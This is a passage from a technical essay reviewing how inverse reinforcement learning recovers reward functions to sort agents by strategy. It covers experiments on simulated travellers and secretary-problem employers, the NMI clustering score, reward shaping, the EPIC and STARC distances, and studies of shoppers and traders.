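Researchers still use PolicyWalk. The system in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples the posterior to decide which demonstration to request next, using PolicyWalk in one kind of environment and a faster successor in another. Its developers also tried a variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling it, but found its uncertainty estimates unreliable. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sampling scales poorly to rewards with many dimensions, but a variational method that relies on a single estimate of the Q-values understates the uncertainty because it does not account for uncertainty about which policy is optimal. Researchers also still use the MAP estimate when a single answer is enough. For example, *Modeling Behavioral Preferences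 of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to infer the preferences of computer intruders.

Sampling takes more computation when the goal is to recognise strategies, because the observer has to run a separate inference for every agent. Qiao and Beling give this as their reason for choosing algorithms that return a single reward vector. When they sort the agents, they therefore give a vector based on three choices the same weight as one based on three hundred.

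## How are strategies told apart in reward space, and how well does it work in simulation?

Agents who choose in similar ways should end up close together in the space of rewards. In their conference paper, Qiao and Beling set out the procedure in five steps:

1. Use the trajectories of all the agents to decide what the states and actions are. Take the transition probabilities from prior knowledge or estimate them from the trajectories.
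2. Assume an MDP for every agent, whether or not an optimal policy of that MDP could match what the agent did.
3. Recover a reward vector for each agent with an IRL algorithm.
4. If some agents have labels, train a classifier on their reward vectors. If none do, run a clustering algorithm on the vectors instead.
5. When a new agent turns up, repeat the first three steps for it and let the classifier assign a label to the resulting vector.

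To sort agents by strategy, the rewards recovered in step 2 only have to be similar for agents who share a strategy and different for agents who don't. Step 2 would be risky if a machine had to act on the recovered reward.

All the agents get the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, so the model can represent differences between them only as differences in reward, even when those differences have nothing to do with what the agents want. Suppose two commuters both want to reach the office quickly, but one takes a detour because she wrongly believes that the barrier on the bridge hardly ever lifts. The procedure gives both of them the same transition probabilities, so it has to attribute her detour to a lower reward for being on the bridge.

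For step 4, Qiao and Beling cluster the points with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. For classification they try four common methods: support vector machines, nearest neighbours, Fisher discriminant analysis and logistic regression. Every agent in a comparison has the same number of trajectories, so k-means can't separate agents by how long the observer watched them.

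### Two baselines that skip the rewards

An observer could also feed the raw record to the same sorting tools without inferring any rewards. Qiao and Beling test two ways of doing this.

*Averaged trajectories* (they call this method "feature trajectory") writes each trajectory as a list of states and actions in order,

f = [s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …],

where every state and every action has a number. It rescales these lists and averages them over all the trajectories of one agent. With trajectories of six steps, each agent becomes a vector of twelve numbers.

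Averaging these numbers can mislead because they are only labels. An agent that is on square 12 after two moves in half of its trajectories and on square 34 in the other half has an average of 23, the same as an agent that is always on square 23 at that point. Averaging actions is worse, since the average of the codes for "north" and "west" may be the code for "south".

*Discounted state visits* ("feature expectation") counts how often the agent was in each state and gives less weight to later visits:

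f = (1/n) × Σ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ),

where n is the number of trajectories, the outer sum runs over trajectories and the inner one over time steps. The function φ describes a state by a list of features between 0 and 1. In the simplest case there is one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. The discount γ is a constant that the user picks, for example 0.95.

This vector doesn't include the actions. In the secretary problem with four applicants, if the first and third are candidates, an employer with cutoff 3 hires the third. An employer with cutoff 4 rejects the third and has to take the fourth, who isn't a candidate. Both visited the states "1" and "3", so they get the same vector although they made opposite choices. The difference appears only over many searches, because an employer who hires early has fewer late candidates on her record.

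A table of how often each agent takes each action in each state would have been a more demanding baseline. It holds the information a policy contains and comes from the same state-action pairs that the IRL algorithms use. Qiao and Beling don't describe testing this baseline, so their results compare recovered rewards with two rather weak alternatives.

### Scoring a clustering

To judge a clustering, one needs a score that doesn't depend on what the clusters are called. The main one in these experiments is *normalised mutual information* (NMI). The entropy H of a labelling measures how uncertain one is about the label of a randomly chosen agent. The mutual information I between the clusters and the true groups is the amount by which knowing an agent's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its group. Strehl and Ghosh (2002), in *Cluster Ensembles*, whose definition Qiao and Beling cite, divide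 it by the geometric mean of the two entropies:

NMI = I(clusters, groups) / √( H(clusters) × H(groups) ).

The score is 1 if the clusters match the groups exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

In the middle of its range, NMI is much lower than the share of agents placed correctly. For two equal groups and a clustering that makes equally many mistakes in each, NMI is 0.03 when 60% of the agents are placed correctly, 0.19 at 75%, 0.53 at 90% and 0.81 at 97%.

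The score also has known biases. One is that random labels get a positive score on average, because chance can push mutual information above zero but never below it (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023, *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*). For 400 agents in two equal groups, a random split scores about 0.002 on average, so a method with a score of that size has done no better than chance.

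They also show that mutual information is biased towards clusterings with too many groups. In the extreme case, putting each of 400 agents from two groups in its own cluster would be useless, but would still give an NMI of 0.34. The bias matters less for k-means, where the user sets the number of clusters in advance, but it is a reason not to read much into middling scores.

### Travellers on a grid

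The first experiment uses the travellers who either keep to the border or cut through the middle. They move on a 10 × 10 grid and can step in four directions or stay put, with the same unreliable moves as in the earlier grid tests. There are two groups of 200 travellers. The observer sees only the first six steps of each trip, and Qiao and Beling average the results over 100 repetitions of the experiment.

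They explain that they chose short trajectories because the raw observations are enough to tell the groups apart when the observer can follow every traveller to the destination. The experiment therefore covers the case where they expected recovered rewards to help most.

The clustering test uses two IRL algorithms: the Gaussian process algorithm, with its preference graphs and smooth prior, and the *projection algorithm*, an older apprenticeship learning method. The projection algorithm starts from a random reward, finds the optimal policy for it and compares that policy's discounted state visits with the agent's. It then shifts the reward towards the features on which the agent scores higher than the policy, and repeats until the two sets of visits nearly match.

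These are the NMI scores for selected numbers of trajectories per traveller:

| Trajectories | Discounted state visits | Averaged trajectories | Projection IRL | Gaussian process IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.812 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 0.048 | 0.815 |
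| 200 | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.815 |

With 16 trajectories per traveller, the Gaussian process rewards score 0.775 and everything else scores below 0.02. If the mistakes fall evenly on both groups, 0.775 means that about 96% of the travellers are in the right cluster. The 16 six-step trajectories give the observer 96 moves by each traveller, and the algorithm estimates 500 rewards from them, one for each of five actions in each of 100 squares. Most of these rewards must come from the smooth prior, since a traveller who takes six steps from a fixed starting square never reaches most of the grid.

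With only four trajectories, the Gaussian process does no better than counting visits, and neither is useful. Qiao and Beling conclude that the advantage of IRL is greater when observations are limited, but on this grid that holds only above a minimum number of trajectories. The Gaussian process's score rises from 0.09 with 8 trajectories to 0.78 with 16, and hardly changes after 30. The baselines improve slowly with more data. Even with 200 trajectories, the averaged-trajectory baseline would place only about 73% of the travellers correctly.

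The plateau is a little strange because the score is exactly 0.8149 with 60, 100 and 200 trajectories, and averages over 100 random runs don't usually agree to four decimals. The preference graphs ignore how often a traveller takes an action, so they may stop changing once every habit has appeared at least once. That would explain the exact agreement only if each row used the same simulated travellers, and the paper doesn't mention whether it did.

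The projection algorithm recovers a reward for every traveller, as the five steps require, but does no better than the baselines, so recovering a reward is not enough by itself to tell strategies apart. Qiao and Beling blame the short trajectories, which they think contain too little to estimate an agent's long-term discounted visits. This seems right, and it also explains why the projection scores stay so close to those for discounted state visits (0.017 against 0.018 with 16 trajectories, and 0.050 for both with 200). The projection algorithm uses only those visits, so it can't recover information missing from them, whereas the Gaussian process algorithm works from the individual choices.

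The projection algorithm can do better when the record is longer. Rucker and colleagues applied an extended version of it to 36 simulated combat matches. Their classifier identified the strategy in 72% of the matches using the recovered rewards, compared with 61% using the discounted visits. The difference is only about four matches, so this is weak evidence.

Qiao and Beling tried to improve the baselines with principal component analysis, which replaces the original numbers with the few combinations that vary most between agents, but found no significant change. They also trained the four classifiers on labelled travellers, each learning from nine tenths of the 400 and predicting the rest, in rotation. The recovered rewards again generally gave better accuracy than the baselines, especially with few and short trajectories. Qiao and Beling remark that the IRL algorithms that are good at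 training apprentices also seem to be good at recognising agents, though a handful of algorithms on two problems is weak evidence of a general pattern.

It is unclear how the simulated travellers were generated, because the preprint and the conference paper describe different methods. In the preprint, which went through four versions between January and March 2013, each group has its own reward function. Each traveller gets that function plus Gaussian noise and follows an optimal policy for the result. In the conference paper, each group has its own policy, and the noise applies to the traveller's choice of actions. Yet all 40 NMI scores in the January preprint are identical to those in the conference paper, so at least one description is probably inaccurate.

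If the travellers differed in their rewards, the result is weaker evidence that IRL can recognise strategies, because IRL is designed to detect differences in rewards. A test in which the travellers differed only in their policies would be closer to recognising strategies. Even that test would be fairly easy, because the travellers' strategies are policies of the same MDP that the observer uses.

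### Employers with different rules

The secretary problem is less friendly, since two of the three rules are not policies of the observer's MDP. To complete that MDP, Qiao and Beling need the chance that an employer who rejects a candidate at position i meets the next candidate at position j. It is

P(j | i, reject) = i / (j(j − 1)) for j > i.

The formula multiplies two probabilities. The first, i/(j − 1), is the probability that the best of the first j − 1 applicants is among the first i, so that there is no candidate between i and j. The second, 1/j, is the probability that applicant j is better than all the earlier ones. With four applicants, an employer who rejects a candidate at position 2 meets the next one at position 3 with probability 1/3 and at position 4 with probability 1/6. Half of the time there are no more candidates, and she ends up with the last applicant. After a hire,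 the model keeps her in the same state.

Each simulated employer follows one of the three rules, with Gaussian noise added to the rule's parameter so that employers using the same rule differ slightly. Each employer solves a series of randomly generated secretary problems, and the observer infers a reward vector from her choices.

In an initial test, the task was to tell the three rules apart when all of them used the same number. The classifiers were right 100% of the time, with the recovered rewards and with the features from the raw data. Qiao and Beling conclude that this problem is easy, and it isn't hard to see why. The same number means very different things in different rules. With the number 15, an employer with a cutoff hires the first candidate from position 15 onwards, while an employer who counts candidates lets fifteen of them go by, which in practice means that she rejects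 everyone. (A further test separated employers with a cutoff from employers who chose at random. For that one, they show plots of rewards from the projection algorithm but report no accuracy.)

The harder test is to tell apart employers who use the same rule with different numbers. Each rule had 300 employers, 100 for each of three numbers, and the test was whether k-means could separate the three groups. The later versions of the work don't give the three numbers, but the January preprint uses 6, 15 and 45 in a comparison with the same group sizes.

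The next table shows the NMI scores for selected numbers of searches per employer. "Raw" is the baseline. Its column in the paper is headed "Action", but from the surrounding text it appears to be discounted state visits. "Reward" is Bayesian IRL, apparently the Gaussian process algorithm.

| Searches | Cutoff: raw | Cutoff: reward | Non-candidates: raw | Non-candidates: reward | Candidates: raw | Candidates: reward |
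|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.550 | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| 11 | 0.385 | 0.689 | 0.292 | 0.719 | 0.184 | 0.497 |
| 41 | 0.836 | 0.968 | 0.568 | 0.922 | 0.452 | 0.653 |
| 71 | 0.912 | 0.992 | 0.646 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.651 |
| 81 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.972 | 0.671 | 0.656 |
| 91 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.654 |

For the cutoff rule, the recovered rewards score 0.55 after a single search, ten times the baseline's score. This is plausible because one search can reveal a good deal about the cutoff, which must lie above the position of the last candidate she rejected and no higher than that of the one she hired. The rewards can reflect these limits because the algorithm uses data on which candidates she rejected and which one she hired. The baseline relies on counts of late candidates, which take time to build up, but after 91 searches it scores almost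 as high as the recovered rewards.

The rule that counts non-candidates gives the most impressive result. The observer fits the wrong model to all of these employers, yet after 91 searches the rewards separate the three groups almost perfectly, with a score of 0.986. The baseline stays at about 0.65, and here more data doesn't close the gap.

Under the candidate-counting rule, the rewards do much better than the baseline at first, but they stop improving at about 0.65 after 41 searches. The baseline keeps improving and does better than the rewards at 81 and 91 searches. Qiao and Beling write that the reward space is "almost always better", but they don't discuss the reason for these two exceptions.

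If the numbers really were 6, 15 and 45, a simple explanation is that employers with the numbers 15 and 45 almost always do the same thing. They reject every candidate and end up with the last applicant. The applicant at position t is the best so far with probability 1/t, so a pool of 100 has on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 candidates, or about 5.2. An employer who lets fifteen candidates go by needs a sixteenth, and the chance that 100 applicants include sixteen candidates is below 1 in 10,000. Even a pool of a million has only about 14 on average. Unless the noise in the employers' numbers was very large, no method could tell the 15 group from the 45 group by watching them.

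The plateau fits this explanation. Suppose that k-means puts those two groups together in one cluster and, because it has to produce three clusters, cuts the remaining group in half. The NMI of that clustering is 0.652, and from 41 searches onwards the rewards score between 0.651 and 0.656. If k-means cut the remaining group less evenly, the score could rise as high as 0.76 without anyone having recognised anything more. The baseline's late lead of 0.01 to 0.03 may therefore say nothing about which method is better. (The same arithmetic could account for the baseline's plateau under the non-candidate rule. In that case, though, the groups did behave differently, as the rewards show.)

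The secretary results are better evidence for the method than the grid results, because the differences between the employers were not built out of rewards. They also give a clearer picture of the method's advantage, which is large when the observer has seen between one and a few dozen searches and, under the cutoff rule, nearly disappears after that. The precision of the scores is harder to judge because the paper gives no measure of their spread.

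Qiao and Beling simulated these employers using rules that psychologists had derived from experiments. They write that the ideal experiment would be to recognise individual people from their hiring decisions, but the raw records from the psychological experiments weren't available to them. They think only harder problems can validate the method, especially problems with human decision-makers or real settings such as investment, gambling and stock trading.

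Real people may differ widely from the simulated employers. Qiao and Beling say that people's choices in the secretary problem tend to look like mixtures of the three rules, whereas each simulated employer sticks to one rule with one number. A person who waits for a run of non-candidates early in the search but takes any candidate near the end doesn't belong to any of the simulated groups, so there would be no true label to check her classification against.

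## Why can recovered rewards separate strategies that the model cannot express?

The two counting rules depend on earlier applicants, whom the states of the observer's MDP leave out. Qiao and Beling call this state space "wholly inadequate" for modelling those rules, yet the recovered rewards sorted the employers who count non-candidates almost perfectly. This is possible because a rule that isn't a policy of the MDP still determines how often the employer hires in each state, and these frequencies differ between rules.

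### How a counting rule looks without its history

Suppose an employer lets two candidates go by and hires the next one (ℓ = 2), and she meets a candidate at position 3. The first applicant is always a candidate, so she hires the third if the second was a candidate too. The second applicant is a candidate with probability 1/2, whether or not the third is.

At position 4, her decision depends on applicants 2 and 3. With probability 1/6 both were candidates, and she has already hired the third. With probability 1/2 exactly one of them was, so two candidates have gone by and she hires the fourth. With probability 1/3 neither was, and she keeps waiting. If she is still searching at position 4, she therefore hires a candidate there with probability (1/2) / (5/6) = 3/5. (This assumes more than four applicants, since she has to hire the last one.)

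The same reasoning works at any later position t before the last. If she is still searching, she has passed over either one or two candidates, and the odds that it was two rather than one are H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 2). She hires a candidate at position t with probability H / (1 + H), which rises slowly towards 1 as t grows. An employer with a cutoff of h = 3 hires every candidate from position 3 onwards. The table compares these two employers with a third, who hires the first candidate to follow at least one non-candidate (k = 1). It gives each employer's chance of hiring a candidate she meets while still searching.

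| Position of the candidate | Cutoff, h = 3 | Candidates, ℓ = 2 | Non-candidates, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.73 | above 0.99 |

All three rules are deterministic, but an observer who knows only the position of the current candidate can't tell. The employer with ℓ = 2 looks to this observer like someone with a cutoff of 3 who often fails to apply it.

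The inference turns this apparent noise into rewards. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of hiring are exp(β × the gap between the Q-values of hiring and rejecting). The frequencies for ℓ = 2 therefore imply a gap of 0 at position 3, 0.41/β at position 4 and 0.61/β at position 5. For the employer with the cutoff, no finite gap is large enough to reproduce her choices exactly, and only the prior keeps her inferred rewards finite. The Gaussian process algorithm also separates the two employers at position 3. It infers that hiring and rejecting are equally good for the ℓ = 2 employer once the data include both actions there, but that the cutoff employer strictly prefers hiring. The model is wrong about how the ℓ = 2 employer decides, but its error is consistent, so other employers with the same rule end up near her in reward space.

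The same reasoning suggests why the groups of employers who count non-candidates were so easy to separate. An employer who waits for k non-candidates in a row can't hire anyone before position k + 2. If the three values of k in that experiment were 6, 15 and 45, the earliest possible hires were at positions 8, 17 and 47. To the observer, these groups look like employers with three well-spaced but blurry cutoffs.

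### Strategies that no observer can separate

Some pairs of rules make the same choices on every possible sequence of applicants. An employer with ℓ = 1 lets one candidate go by and hires the next. Since the first applicant is always a candidate, she rejects the first applicant and hires the next candidate, as a cutoff of h = 2 prescribes. Every record therefore has the same probability under both rules, and neither more data nor a better algorithm can distinguish them.

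The two employers follow different rules but make the same choices in the original problem, so an observer could separate them only by changing the problem. Suppose that both compare applicants with last year's secretary, and that only somebody better than her counts as a candidate. The first applicant may then not be a candidate. If the second applicant is the first candidate, the employer with the cutoff hires that person and the one who counts candidates doesn't.

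### What the state-action counts leave out

There are also strategies that differ in their observable behaviour but still get the same recovered rewards. Let n(s, a) be the number of times the observer saw the agent take action a in state s. The likelihood has one factor for each observed choice, and factors with the same state and action are equal, so

p(O | r) = Π p(a | s, r)^n(s, a),

where the product runs over all states and actions. The trajectories affect the likelihood only through these counts. If the observer uses the same prior and the same known transition probabilities for every agent, then the posterior, its mean and its peak are all functions of the counts as well.

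A calculation can't add information about something its inputs don't reflect. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality, and here it takes the form

I(strategy; recovered reward) ≤ I(strategy; counts) ≤ I(strategy; trajectories),

where I is mutual information. A random starting point in the algorithm adds noise, but it can't add information about the strategy. The Gaussian process algorithm, whose preference graphs ignore how often an action occurred, uses even less than the counts. In their preprint, Qiao and Beling assume that the reward function "has encoded the agent's underlying decision strategies". For the counting rules, the most it can encode is the effect of the strategy on the counts.

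The second inequality also involves a real loss. An employer who hires at random, using the table's frequencies as probabilities (0.50 at position 3, 0.60 at position 4 and so on), visits each state as often on average as the employer with ℓ = 2, because where the next candidate appears depends only on the current position. As the number of searches grows, their tables of counts approach the same proportions, and an IRL algorithm that works from the counts can't tell them apart. An observer who reads the individual trajectories can do so after a few searches, because the employer with ℓ = 2 only ever hires the third candidate in a search, while the random employer will soon hire a second or a fourth.

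The observer loses this information when he adds the searches together. Within a single search each position occurs at most once, so the counts still show which candidates came before the hire. In the pooled counts, he can no longer match a decision with the candidates who preceded it. (The baseline of discounted state visits isn't subject to the same limit. In this MDP each step is one candidate, so the weight of a visit depends on how many candidates came earlier. With a discount of 0.95 that is only a faint trace of the history, but the counts don't have it.)

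The obvious remedy is to add the missing history to the states. Qiao and Beling remark that this makes the state space exponentially larger, which is true if each state has to list all the earlier candidates. That seems too pessimistic here, because the three rules need only three numbers: the current position, the number of candidates so far and the position of the previous candidate. For 100 applicants, this gives about 162,000 states, which a computer can handle. But a few dozen searches would visit only a tiny fraction of them, so nearly all of the reward vector would come from the prior. The observer would also have to suspect in advance that employers count candidates.

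### What the prior and the smoothing contribute

Part of the recovered rewards' success in the experiments comes from weak baselines. If the rewards can't contain more information than the counts, the rest must come from how the inference arranges that information. K-means uses only the distances between vectors, and those distances can be very different in two representations of the same information.

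Suppose the observer has one search from each of three employers. The first two have a cutoff of 40. One rejects a candidate at position 38 and hires at 41, and the other rejects at 36 and hires at 43. The third has a cutoff of 10, rejects at 8 and hires at 13. All three also reject the first applicant. If each search is written as a table of counts, any two tables differ by 1 in exactly four cells, so the Euclidean distance between any two employers is 2 and k-means has no basis for grouping the first two together.

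If we spread each count over neighbouring positions using a bell curve with a standard deviation of five positions, then rescale each result to length 1, the distance between the two employers with a cutoff of 40 falls to about 0.4, while both remain 2 away from the third. This adds only an assumption about which positions are alike. The Gaussian process algorithm's prior makes the same assumption by giving nearby states similar rewards.

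The same smoothing could improve the baseline missing from the experiments, the table of action frequencies. For each position s, the observer could estimate how often the employer hires by

f(s) = Σ k(s, j) n(j, hire) / Σ k(s, j) [n(j, hire) + n(j, reject)],

where the sums run over all positions j and the weight k(s, j) shrinks with the distance between s and j. He would then give these smoothed frequencies to k-means, with no rewards, Q-values or discounting.

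In the secretary problem, smoothed frequencies would probably separate strategies about as well as the rewards do, and with many searches they might do better. After enough searches, for example, employers with ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 3 have both sometimes hired and sometimes rejected a candidate at every position from 4 onwards, so their preference graphs differ only at position 3. Their frequencies differ far more widely, with 0.60 against 0.17 at position 4 and 0.73 against 0.44 at position 10.

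The case for inferring rewards is better on the grid. A traveller heading for one square may go north from some places and east from others. A table of frequencies doesn't connect these moves, and smoothing doesn't help if the places are far apart. A reward function can explain both by giving one square a high reward, because the Q-values depend on where each move leads. This should help when the agents' strategies are ways of pursuing rewards, but it is less obviously useful for employers who count. Only an experiment that includes the smoothed frequencies can show how much of the reported advantage comes from IRL.

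### Equal agents with unequal rewards

Two agents who behave identically can have very different rewards, a problem for comparing agents in reward space that a table of frequencies avoids. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. If the observer's algorithm picks among them arbitrarily, k-means will sort agents by those arbitrary choices.

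Constant shifts and positive scaling, which leave the optimal policies unchanged, are the simplest of these differences. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family, *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

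The added terms cancel along a trajectory. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, which is the same amount after discounting. In the long run, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that. A constant shift is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: adding any other kind of term can change which policies are optimal, unless one assumes more about the MDP.

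Shaping doesn't affect an agent that makes mistakes either, because it lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the Boltzmann rule depends only on the differences between them. Scaling does affect such an agent. If β is fixed, doubling the rewards leads to fewer mistakes, so the length of a reward vector can give some indication of how consistent the agent is.

The two-state world from the account of Bayesian inference shows that ordinary distance can be badly misleading. These three reward functions give each move its own reward, and γ is 0.9. Shaping the first with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 gives the second.

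| Reward function | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prefers B, shaped | 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Prefers A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with either of the first two reward functions always goes to B, while an agent with the last always goes to A. The Euclidean distance between the first two is 13.5, but the distance between the unshaped reward function and its opposite is only 2.

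Qiao and Beling's rewards still clustered well, probably because of the prior. All shaped versions of a reward function have the same likelihood, so the MAP estimate is the version with the highest prior probability. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, that is the version nearest to zero, and there is only one. If the four moves have independent priors with equal variance, both reward functions that prefer B have the same nearest version, about (−0.47, 0.02, −0.02, 0.47). Two employers with the same counts therefore get the same recovered reward, even though other rewards would also explain their choices.

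This protection is incomplete because the Gaussian process algorithm tunes its prior separately for each agent. Two employers with the same rule and slightly different records may get different priors, and the algorithm may then choose differently shaped versions of similar rewards. The maximum likelihood algorithm has no prior, so it lacks this protection.

### Measuring distance between reward functions

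An observer can also remove the irrelevant differences himself before he compares two agents. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance for this purpose, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It begins by replacing each reward function with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ m(s′) − m(s) − γ m̄.

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving s, taken over randomly drawn actions and next states, and m̄ is the average of m over randomly drawn states. Shaping changes these averages by amounts that cancel its effect on the reward of each move. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale, so the distance is 0 for reward functions that differ only by scaling and shaping, and 1 for exact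 opposites.

In the two-state world, with both states equally likely in the averages, the two reward functions that make B the better choice have the same standard version, (−0.45, 0.45, −0.45, 0.45). The one that makes A the better choice has the same numbers with opposite signs. The distance between the identical agents drops from 13.5 to 0, and the opposite agents are at the maximum EPIC distance.

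EPIC ignores the transition probabilities so that the distance remains meaningful if the environment changes. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much an agent with one reward function can lose by following the optimal policy for the other, even under new transition probabilities. But when the observer knows the transition probabilities, as in the secretary problem, ignoring them makes EPIC count differences that don't matter to the agent. Only the expected reward of an action matters there, so moving reward from one possible next state to another changes nothing for the agent if the expectation stays the same.

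Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove these differences too. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that all work in the same way: put each reward function into a standard version, divide the result by its size, and measure how far apart the two results are. One choice for the standard version is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s),

where V is the value under some fixed policy, such as moving at random, and the expectation uses the true transition probabilities. This is how much better action a is than what the fixed policy would do in s. In the two-state world it gives the same four numbers as EPIC, because an agent that moves at random is equally likely to arrive in either state.

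The STARC distance between two reward functions is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the distance is small if and only if optimising either reward function can cause only a small loss under the other. EPIC doesn't give this guarantee. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random MDPs, the correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

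STARC would be easy to add to Qiao and Beling's procedure. If the size and the final distance are both Euclidean, the observer can standardise every recovered reward vector and then run k-means as before. I expect removing shaping to be harmless at worst, but dividing by the size is riskier. An employer who applies her cutoff strictly and one who often ignores it may have rewards that point in nearly the same direction, and the division would remove much of the difference between them.

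Standardising also leaves some differences that the agent's behaviour doesn't support. Gleave and colleagues give the example of one reward function that ranks three states A, B, C and another that ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A goes there under either function. The two functions rank some policies differently, so their STARC distance isn't 0, but an observer who only sees the agent go to A has no evidence for either ordering. Any distance the observer finds between two such agents comes from his prior.

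In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) used distances of this kind to recognise agents. They created agents with different policies in seven settings, including a grid, the computer game StarCraft II and hospital records, and recovered several reward functions for each agent from separate sets of trajectories. A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicted which agent each reward function came from. They compared plain correlation distance, EPIC, DARD (a relative of EPIC that accounts for transition probabilities) and their own variant, SRRD.

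SRRD is designed for records that cover few of the possible moves, as is usual in recognition. On a 10 × 10 grid there are at least 10,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will experience fewer than 400 of them. Computing EPIC's averages then requires rewards that the observer doesn't have.

Across the 21 pairings of setting and IRL algorithm, average accuracy was about 68% with plain correlation, 71% with EPIC or DARD, and 75% with SRRD. Removing shaping therefore makes agents only modestly easier to recognise. The choice of IRL algorithm could matter much more. In a simulated drone battle, plain correlation reached 90% accuracy with one algorithm's rewards and 53% with another's. Plain correlation already ignores shifts and scaling, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy an observer would gain by replacing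 the Euclidean distances that k-means uses.

Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because it needs value functions, which take a lot of computation in large environments, though the computation would be negligible in an MDP as small as the secretary problem. They also didn't test a classifier that works from action frequencies. They justify using rewards instead of the original trajectories by calling rewards "succinct" and "robust", and a comparison with that classifier would have tested this assumption.

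## Does the method work beyond small simulations?

Qiao and Beling's group has run several harder tests of the kind they called for, some of them before the 2013 papers. In most of these studies, nobody knew which strategies the agents used. Anything that affects an agent's choices, including the circumstances it faced, can produce neat clusters in reward space. So to show that the clusters correspond to strategies, the observer has to know the strategies from some other source, for example because he programmed the agents.

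### Shoppers

In *Use of Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identity Prediction*, Hayes, Bao and colleagues (2011) recorded people buying presents on Walmart's website. Each participant shopped four times, each time with a description of the recipient, a budget of $100 and five minutes.

The researchers sorted the site's pages into ten types, such as department pages, lists of items and the checkout. An action is the type of page to view next, and the state is the number of pages of each type the shopper has seen so far. If each type had a fixed reward, an optimal shopper would look at the best type for ever, so the reward shrinks with repetition:

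R(s, a) = w_a × (M − (s_a + 1)),

where s_a is the number of pages of type a already seen and M is the most that anyone would want to see. The ten weights w_a are the shopper's recovered reward. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1.

A program infers the weights by grid search rather than Bayesian inference. It tries every combination of weights in steps of 0.05 (a full grid has about ten million), works out the optimal sequence of pages for each, and compares it with what the shopper did. The comparison uses the running total of reward after every page, so the same pages in a different order count as a different sequence. If several combinations fit equally well, the program picks the one with the smallest average distance to the others.

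From the ten weights, Hayes and colleagues identified a shopper's gender 68% of the time and which of three categories their college major fell into 66% of the time. Gender and major are not decision strategies, and the shoppers' true strategies were unknown. The researchers also admit that no theory predicts that men and women shop differently.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of participants or the size of each group. Hayes and colleagues distinguished commerce students from everyone else with 86% accuracy, but if commerce students made up 14% of the sample, always answering "not commerce" would be just as accurate. A better guide is the chance that a randomly chosen commerce student gets a higher commerce score than a randomly chosen student from another group, which was 0.81 (guessing gives 0.5). The equivalent figure for gender was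 0.745. The scores do seem to contain some signal, but the paper doesn't report testing them on shoppers whose data hadn't been used to build them.

They argue that IRL has an advantage over counting page visits because people choose the next page in response to the current one. But the state in their model is a list of page counts, which leaves out the current page, and they don't test plain page counts as an alternative. They propose watching the same person do the same task several times and checking whether the recovered rewards stay the same. If they did, that would be much better evidence that the rewards capture a strategy.

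### Traders

The trading studies began with known strategies. In *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies*, Yang, Paddrik and colleagues (2012) studied simulated traders in a simulated market for E-Mini S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on an American share index. The observer could run the simulation long enough to see each trader's complete policy, and Ng and Russell's linear method then identified the strategies fairly accurately.

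Real traders are less cooperative. Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015), in *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, used four weeks of actual order messages from the same market. Their MDP has five variables: the trader's current holding, and the imbalance between buy and sell orders at four price levels. Each is high, neutral or low, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. A trader can place or cancel an order in one of ten price ranges, or buy or sell at once at the market price, which makes 22 actions. (Later in the paper there are 30.)

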